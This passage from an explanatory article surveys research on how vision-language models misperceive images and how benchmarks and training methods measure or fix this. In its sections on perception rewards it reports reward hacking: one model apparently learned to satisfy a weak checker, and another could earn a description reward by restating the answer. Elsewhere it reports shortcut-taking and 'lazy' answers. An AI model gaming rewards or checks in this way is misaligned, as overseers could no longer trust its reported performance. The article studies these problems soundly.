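E is the total attention to the image, p is how that attention spreads across the image, and D measures how much two such patterns differ. The weight w is the model's confidence in the right answer, so the training copies attention mainly from questions the model can answer. The factor of 5 brings the attention terms up to the scale of the answer error.

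The table shows the changes in accuracy for five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Format | Average change (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (small objects in large images) | Multiple choice | +1.9 | +0.4 to +3.0 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and altered images) | Yes/no | +0.8 | −2.7 to +3.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | Multiple choice | +0.7 | −0.5 to +2.7 |
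| HRBench-8K (very large images) | Multiple choice | +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.3 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | Yes/no | +0.1 | −1.3 to +1.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions shown as screenshots) | Multiple choice | 0.0 | −0.8 to +0.4 |

All five models also improved on MME, a yes/no benchmark scored in points, by an average of 40 points on scores of more than 2,100. V\* is the only benchmark in the table on which every model improved. Its published percentages fit a test of 233 questions, and on a test of that size the gains amount to between one and seven more correct answers per model.

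The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.5% on four of the benchmarks. Fan and colleagues' method raised the average to 64.0%, but only to 62.6% when they left out the attention terms. The gain also nearly vanished when they used 4, 12 or 16 vectors instead of 8, with averages between 62.4% and 62.9%. Since the method worked well only with 8 vectors, part of its success may be due to the choice of that number.

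Training takes three to six hours on one graphics processor and adjusts only about 60,000 numbers. But it requires access to the model's internals, so developers could use it and ordinary chatbot users could not.

### Rewarding correct perception

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For questions about images, the score usually depends on the final answer. A model that misreads a diagram but guesses correctly still gets full marks, so training can reinforce the misreading.

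In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a reward for describing the picture accurately. They collected correct solutions to 1,442 geometry problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had a language model extract the visual facts in them, such as the length of a line. During training, another language model checked how many of these facts appeared in each response. A response that stated four of five facts earned 0.8 for perception, in addition to its reward for the answer.

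Adding the perception reward to the same training raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across eight benchmarks. The largest gain was 3.6 points on MMMU, a test of college subjects, and accuracy fell slightly on one benchmark. Xiao and colleagues also measured perception on 50 problems before and after training. It changed significantly with the perception reward (p = 0.04) but not with training on answers alone. Fifty problems are too few to rule out a modest improvement from training on answers alone.

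The reward depends on a capable checker. With a weak checker, the perception score quickly approached its maximum, but the trained model did worse than the original on two mathematics benchmarks. It had apparently learned to satisfy the checker. The reward also made responses more repetitive, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use the model as its own checker:

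1. The model sees the image and the question, then writes a visual description, its reasoning and an answer.
2. The same model gets the question and the description, without the image, and answers again.
3. The first answer earns a reward if it is right, and the description earns a separate reward if the second answer is right.

Rewarding the model's description of the picture as well as its answer raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.5 to 3.5 points over training on the same data with a reward for the answer alone. In the example given, training took about 13 hours instead of 10.5. The model can still earn the description reward by stating the answer in the description, even if it doesn't describe the picture faithfully.

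Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly when its description didn't contain enough information to support the answer. They report that the perception reward lowered this shortcut rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the simple average of their seven benchmark figures is 8.7% with or without the reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 9.1% to 8.4%. The evidence that the method improves accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces shortcuts.

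Newer methods are designed to locate mistakes more precisely. *MIRL* (2026) gives the description of the picture its own reward, so that training can distinguish a misread picture from faulty reasoning. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) checks individual claims about the picture in the model's reasoning.

### Zooming in

Some models can enlarge part of an image while they reason. The model names a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the crop becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. OpenAI's o3 popularised the approach, according to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026). A crop can supply detail that the model couldn't make out in the full picture, which a request for more thought can't do.

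The gains vary widely. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models with and without the tool on five benchmarks of fine visual detail. Changes in score ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3, and using the tool took far more tokens. On V\*, the gains ranged from zero for DeepEyes to 6.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Training a model to zoom can also improve it in ways that have little to do with zooming. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a crop tool and tested them with and without it throughout training. Changes in the benefit from the tool made up 30% of the total measured change for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The benefit shrank for Qwen3-VL-8B because its accuracy improved faster without the tool than with it. Training without any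 tool produced nearly the same tool-free accuracy.

Ma and colleagues then looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong before and after training, even when it could zoom. In 271 of them, the model never used the zoom tool. They examined 100 of these cases and judged that the model should have used it in 82. That resembles laziness, although they don't show that zooming would have produced the right answer. In the 99 cases where the model did zoom, it chose the wrong region 52 times and found the right region but still answered wrongly 37 times. In the other 10, the detail remained hard to see.

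### Effort settings and automatic routing

Developers of reasoning models offer settings that control how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic describes its effort setting as a trade-off between thoroughness and the number of tokens Claude uses. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, at the default level, "high", Claude almost always thinks before answering, while at "low" it skips thinking for simple tasks. A yes/no question about a man's cap looks simple, so it is the kind of question a model would rush at a low setting.

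OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with automatic routing, in which software chose a fast or slow mode for each request, and then added manual controls, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. A later help page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, still described "a single auto-switching system".

More recent versions of ChatGPT give users more control over how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers that sets how much thought goes into each response, and a Think button for free users. For GPT-6, OpenAI says the Instant setting on Plus and Pro doesn't automatically move to a higher level for complex requests. Typing "think harder" doesn't change the level either, so users who want more reasoning have to select it.

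At higher reasoning settings, users wait longer and reach their usage limits sooner. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) therefore recommends starting with the best available model at its lowest reasoning setting and raising it if the result is unsatisfactory. This works when users can tell that an answer is poor, but a lazy "yes" looks just like a correct one, so they may see no reason to try again.

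More reasoning may also do little to improve perception. On Humanity's First Exam, a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, more reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

### Can long reasoning drift away from the image?

Earlier studies found that some models rely less on an image as their responses get longer. Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make this worse by encouraging "thinking over seeing", but they didn't themselves test the effect of longer reasoning.

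Wang and colleagues describe a V\* question that a model called Mini-o3 answered correctly without its cropping tool. With the tool, it kept zooming in on irrelevant parts of the picture and failed to reach the right answer. On average, Mini-o3's later crops also helped less than its earlier ones. But long reasoning that adds nothing isn't always drift. In about 58% of the runs where crops contributed nothing, the models had already settled on their final answer before the first crop.

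A similar loss can happen during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 400 steps, rewarding correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but it became slightly worse at finding things in a picture. In a separate test, the model had to find a named point on a plot and read its coordinate, in two versions of the plot with different answers. It got both versions right 45.5% of the time before training and about 41% afterwards.

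None of this measures how much drift affects ordinary answers. A direct test would interrupt a model's reasoning at several points and replace the image with one that calls for a different answer. If later replacements changed the final answer less often, the model would be relying less on the image and more on what it had already written.

### Closer looking or longer answers?

If a remedy works by making a model use the image, corrupting the visual information should remove the benefit. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing each crop a model selected with one from elsewhere in the same image. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V\* with the crops it selected and 83.8% with random ones, so the content of the crops did not improve its score.

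They also measured the model's lead, which is the probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one. A requested crop raised DeepEyes' lead by 0.41 on average, but a random crop raised it by 0.36. Most of the increase therefore came from making the request. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tool requests in general.

Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B clearly depended on their crops. When they were given random crops, their V\* scores fell from about 90% to 24% and 30%, respectively. Part of the drop came from runs in which the model detected the wrong crop and kept requesting another until it ran out of attempts, but accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers required an answer. Still, Mini-o3 used the tool well in only 45% of its runs, and Qwen3-VL-8B in only 21%. In most of the others, the crops added nothing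 or the model was already confident before it zoomed.

Ye and colleagues applied the same idea to training by replacing every training image with a plain grey one. When tested on real images, the 3-billion-parameter model still improved 52% as much as it did after training with real images, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved 78% as much. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on seeing the training images.

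They then designed questions that a model could answer only by looking at the image. In one, the model had to give the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a plot, which the question did not name. A second version of the plot moved that point sideways, which changed the answer. After 100 steps of training on such questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced almost none of the early gain. When a caption gave away the answer during training, the gain was nearly two thirds smaller. These plots are artificial, but the experiment shows that training can teach a model to look at the image if that is the only way to earn the reward.

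The learned prompt tokens don't make the answer longer, so their small gains can't come from extra reasoning. Effort settings let a model use more tokens, but those tokens may not concern the image. Describe-first prompting has yet to be compared with asking for an equally long description of something irrelevant. If describing the cap corrected the answer and describing the wall behind it did not, the benefit would come from what the model had seen of the cap.

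## What do benchmark scores show about capability and perception?

Two models can both score 60% on a three-option test although one knows twice as much as the other. Suppose the first has 80% of the facts, picks a wrong option for a third of those, and guesses on the rest. The second has only 40% of the facts but never slips on them, and it also guesses on the rest. If K is the share of facts a model has, s the share of those it gets wrong anyway, and g its success rate on the facts it lacks, then

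closed score = K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g

This gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6 for the first model and 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6 for the second. Careless answers raise s, which lowers the score, while guessing and shortcuts raise g, which increases it. The score equals K only when these two effects cancel.

The standard correction for guessing doesn't solve this, because it assumes that a model always answers correctly when it knows the fact. It gives both models 40%, which is correct for the second model but only half the true figure for the first.

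### Errors in both directions on the same objects

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports large errors of both kinds on pictures of objects made of 10 to 15 blocks. The researchers asked twelve open models how many blocks each object had. Accuracy was 39 points higher on average when the models were given five options, although lucky guesses could add at most 20 points. The researchers had deliberately put the right number third every time. With the images removed, Gemma4-31B always chose the third option and scored 100%.

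The usual chance level can also be too low when some answers are more common than others. In a yes/no task about whether an object had a column above a certain height, the best model scored 90%. Correcting for a chance level of 50% gives 80%. But always giving the more common answer would have scored 77%, and correcting for that instead gives 57%.

The same study found information in the models that their answers didn't show. When asked how many blocks of each colour an object had, Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3% of objects. A small program trained on the image vectors that reach the language model got every count right for 65%. Of 30 human volunteers, 28 answered correctly.

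These counting failures look more like inability than laziness. Asking about one colour at a time barely helped the twelve open models, so there is no sign that a different request would have produced the right counts. As in Fu and colleagues' tests, the problem was in the language model, not the image encoder. When the researchers trained only the language model on 800 examples, it got every count right for 68.6% of objects.

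Even then, the model often failed to use counts it could report. It correctly named the most common colours 35% of the time from the pictures and 74% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. A test that asked only about the most common colours would have greatly understated how well the model had learned to count.

### Right once or right every time

A benchmark usually reports how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often it is right every time. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with different details. In one family, a question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another asks for the colours of all the vowels in a phrase.

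Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If r of n answers are right, and we draw k of the n at random, the chance that at least one of them is right is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

and the chance that all of them are right is

pass^k = C(r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. Any four of its answers include a right one, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

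To get a family's every-time score, the researchers multiply the pass^4 scores of its four questions. If the model gets three questions right all six times and misses the fourth once, 23 of its 24 answers are right (96%), but the family's every-time score is 33%.

These are the results for seven of the models at their highest tested reasoning setting, in per cent.

| Model | One try | Four tries at a question, all right | Four tries at each question in a family, all 16 right |
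|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right.

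A low family score can come from consistent errors as well as from answers that vary between runs. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came from about 11 questions that it kept getting wrong, while GPT-6 Luna gave mixed answers to roughly a quarter of the questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

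Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail, since the models were right at least once in almost every family of four questions. That standard is very low, because a model needs only one right answer in 16, to any of the four questions, and random guessing among four options would meet it 99% of the time. It also hides the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra never got right.

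### Is inconsistency a sign of low effort?

More reasoning made the models more reliable, but mostly on text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from high to low cut its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across the 18 models, the higher setting raised scores by an average of 28.5 points for following strict instructions and 1.9 points for counting objects. Low effort can therefore explain many of the text errors at low settings, but few of the visual ones.

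Most of the remaining errors were visual. A judge model attributed 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving an image, and a second judge put the share at 72%. Images accompanied 58% of the questions. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail the researchers had changed.

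Within each family of four similar questions, different models tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, and it accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Random slips should fall evenly across the four questions, so something about that question was probably hard for models in general.

People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people answered the first question in each family, and the researchers kept only families where at least three of them were right. Even so, individual accuracy was 91%, below the single-try scores of the top five models. If each answer independently had a 91% chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster more than this assumes, and nobody tested people on whole families, so we don't know how the models'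 family scores compare with human ones.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it at least once in four tries. This filter didn't directly target 16 of the 18 models in the main results, because they came out after the questions were finished. But the error rates are still likely to be higher than on everyday questions that people find equally difficult.

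### Short-answer tests of perception

GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam with one try per question. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models on another set of questions that people find easy, made up of 2,876 short-answer questions about images. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it was right at least once in three tries on only 65.6% of the questions. The table shows this percentage for four of the models.

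| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 89.9 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 61.9 |
| Tracing lines | 84.0 | 80.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| Recognising text content | 45.3 | 42.3 | 27.0 | 16.8 |
| Counting | 27.5 | 22.9 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| All questions | 65.6 | 63.9 | 42.2 | 37.2 |

The benchmark has no overall human score to compare with the models' scores. The researchers kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly within 60 seconds, so human accuracy on the final set is 100% by design. They also removed questions that were too easy for models, but don't say which models they used or what counted as too easy. The gap between people and models therefore comes partly from how the questions were selected. It shows that thousands of such questions exist, but not how often users would encounter one.

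Repeating a question can't by itself show why a model got it wrong. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Four models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries, probably because they relied on a language prior. Another question asks how many rings match the colour of a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. Those answers look like rough estimates, which could come from low effort or from an inability to keep track of so many rings.

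In *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to measure perception separately from reasoning and knowledge. They looked for the first mistake in models' responses to 42 existing benchmarks and used the perceptual ones to define ten basic abilities. They then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions that each test one ability. None of the sixteen leading models they tested reached 60% in July 2026, and models with similar overall scores often had very different strengths.

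A tendency to say "yes" can't cause low scores on these two benchmarks, so such scores are stronger evidence of a perceptual problem than low scores on yes/no questions. But neither benchmark tests the same detail in a second format, so we can't tell how many of the details that models got wrong they could have described.

### A full report on one model

A tester needs several scores on the same content to tell these possibilities apart. For example, a model might answer questions about one detail in each of 200 pictures, in four formats. The right answer is "yes" for half of the yes/no questions. The multiple-choice questions have four options in random order. The tester asks every question four times with the picture and once without it. All figures are in per cent.

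| Format | Right on the first try | Corrected for guessing | Right without the picture | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 76 | 52 | 56 | 68 |
| Multiple choice | 88 | 84 | 52 | 83 |
| Short answer | 66 | 66 | 6 | 58 |
| Description | 70 | 70 | 3 | 61 |

From the uncorrected scores, the model seems better at yes/no questions than at descriptions. The correction for guessing reverses the order.

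On yes/no questions, a model that can describe 70% of the details and guesses on the rest should score 85%. This model scores 76%, so it must be getting some questions wrong about details it can describe. Comparing its descriptions with its yes/no answers item by item shows how many.

| | Description right | Description wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no right** | 112 | 40 | 152 |
| **Yes/no wrong** | 28 | 20 | 48 |
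| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model fails the yes/no question on 28 of the 140 details it describes correctly, or 20%. Those 28 are 58% of the 48 yes/no questions it fails, which is its lazy rate. It also answers 40 yes/no questions correctly about details it can't describe. Guessing would get about 30 of these right, and would get 40 or more less than 1% of the time. Some of the correct answers probably come from a shortcut, or from seeing enough to answer the question but not enough to describe the detail. The yes/no score therefore understates what the model sees in some cases and overstates it in others.

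Knowing 70% of the facts and guessing on the rest would give the model 77.5% on the multiple-choice questions. It scores 88%, so the options are helping it by more than luck. Without the pictures it scores 52%, when chance is 25%, so the text contains usable clues. Rewriting the wrong options would help to show whether the model relies on those clues when it has the picture.

The 56% score on yes/no questions without the picture is much weaker evidence of clues in the questions. With 200 questions, guessing would often score between 43% and 57%.

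Across four runs of the same yes/no questions, the model gets 152 right the first time and 136 right every time, so 16 of its right answers are unstable. The number of the 28 lazy answers that recur is more useful. If 24 of them are wrong every time, random variation between runs can't explain those 24. Yes-bias is the most likely cause if the right answer to 22 of the 24 is "no", and the tester can check by reversing the wording. If the right answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no", and most of the errors disappear at a higher reasoning setting, low effort becomes a better explanation.

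The model may be unable to identify the 20 details it gets wrong in both formats. A tester could enlarge the relevant part of the picture and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, it probably couldn't make out the detail at the original size.

All of this depends on the grader marking the descriptions reliably. If it rejects one correct description in ten, the model's true description accuracy is about 78% rather than the measured 70%, and some of the apparent shortcuts are marking errors.

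### When is a right answer evidence that the model used the image?

A correct answer is good evidence that a model used the image if the model would have been unlikely to give that answer without it. The imaginary model is about 1.7 times as likely to pick the right option with the image as without it (88% against 52%), but about 23 times as likely to give a correct description (70% against 3%). One correct description is therefore much better evidence that the model used the image than one correct choice.

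Even a large drop in accuracy when images are removed shows only that the model needed something in the picture, which may not be the object the question asks about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Without images, accuracy fell from at least 94% to between 50% and 57%, so the models depended on the pictures. But when the researchers blacked out the object in pictures that contained it, the models still answered that it was there 67% to 94% of the time.

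Some of those answers were reasonable, because the black shape kept the object's outline. Covering the whole area with a black box lowered the range to 44–84%. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. Six models still said "yes" in 27–63% of cases. The models seem to have relied partly on the surroundings, such as a baseball field that makes a glove likely. They could have used the same cues to answer the original questions correctly.

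A model can also reach the right answer after misreading the picture, or before seeing the part that matters. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in 29% of a leading model's correct answers to visual reasoning problems. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested models on fragmented or delayed images and found that 39% of correct answers came before the necessary evidence had appeared. Counting only answers given after the evidence appeared lowered accuracy from 42% to 27%.

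It is more informative to change the detail and see whether the answer changes with it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, made 687 pairs of nearly identical pictures with the same question but different right answers. In one kind of edit, for example, a label on a weight changes from 8 kg to 4 kg. They measured pair accuracy, the share of pairs where a model gets both pictures right, and

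collapse rate = (pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer to both pictures) / (pairs with at least one right answer)

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |

When GPT-4o answered correctly for at least one picture in a pair, it gave the same answer for both about half the time. In those cases, its correct answer was no evidence that it had used the detail that differed between the pictures. The newer models repeated their answers this way far less often.

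A low collapse rate alone doesn't show that a model perceives the pictures correctly, because random answers also change from one picture to the next. Guessing among four options would give a collapse rate of about 29%, and guessing on open questions would give one close to zero. Kimi K2.6 has the lowest rate in the table but gets both pictures right in fewer than half of the pairs. High pair accuracy is harder to reach by luck, since guessing among four options would get both pictures right in only 6% of pairs.

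Those results come from asking about each picture in a separate conversation. When Zhu and colleagues showed the second picture later in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 80% to 49% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 77%. So a model that uses the relevant detail in a fresh conversation may fail to use it after answering the same question about a similar picture.
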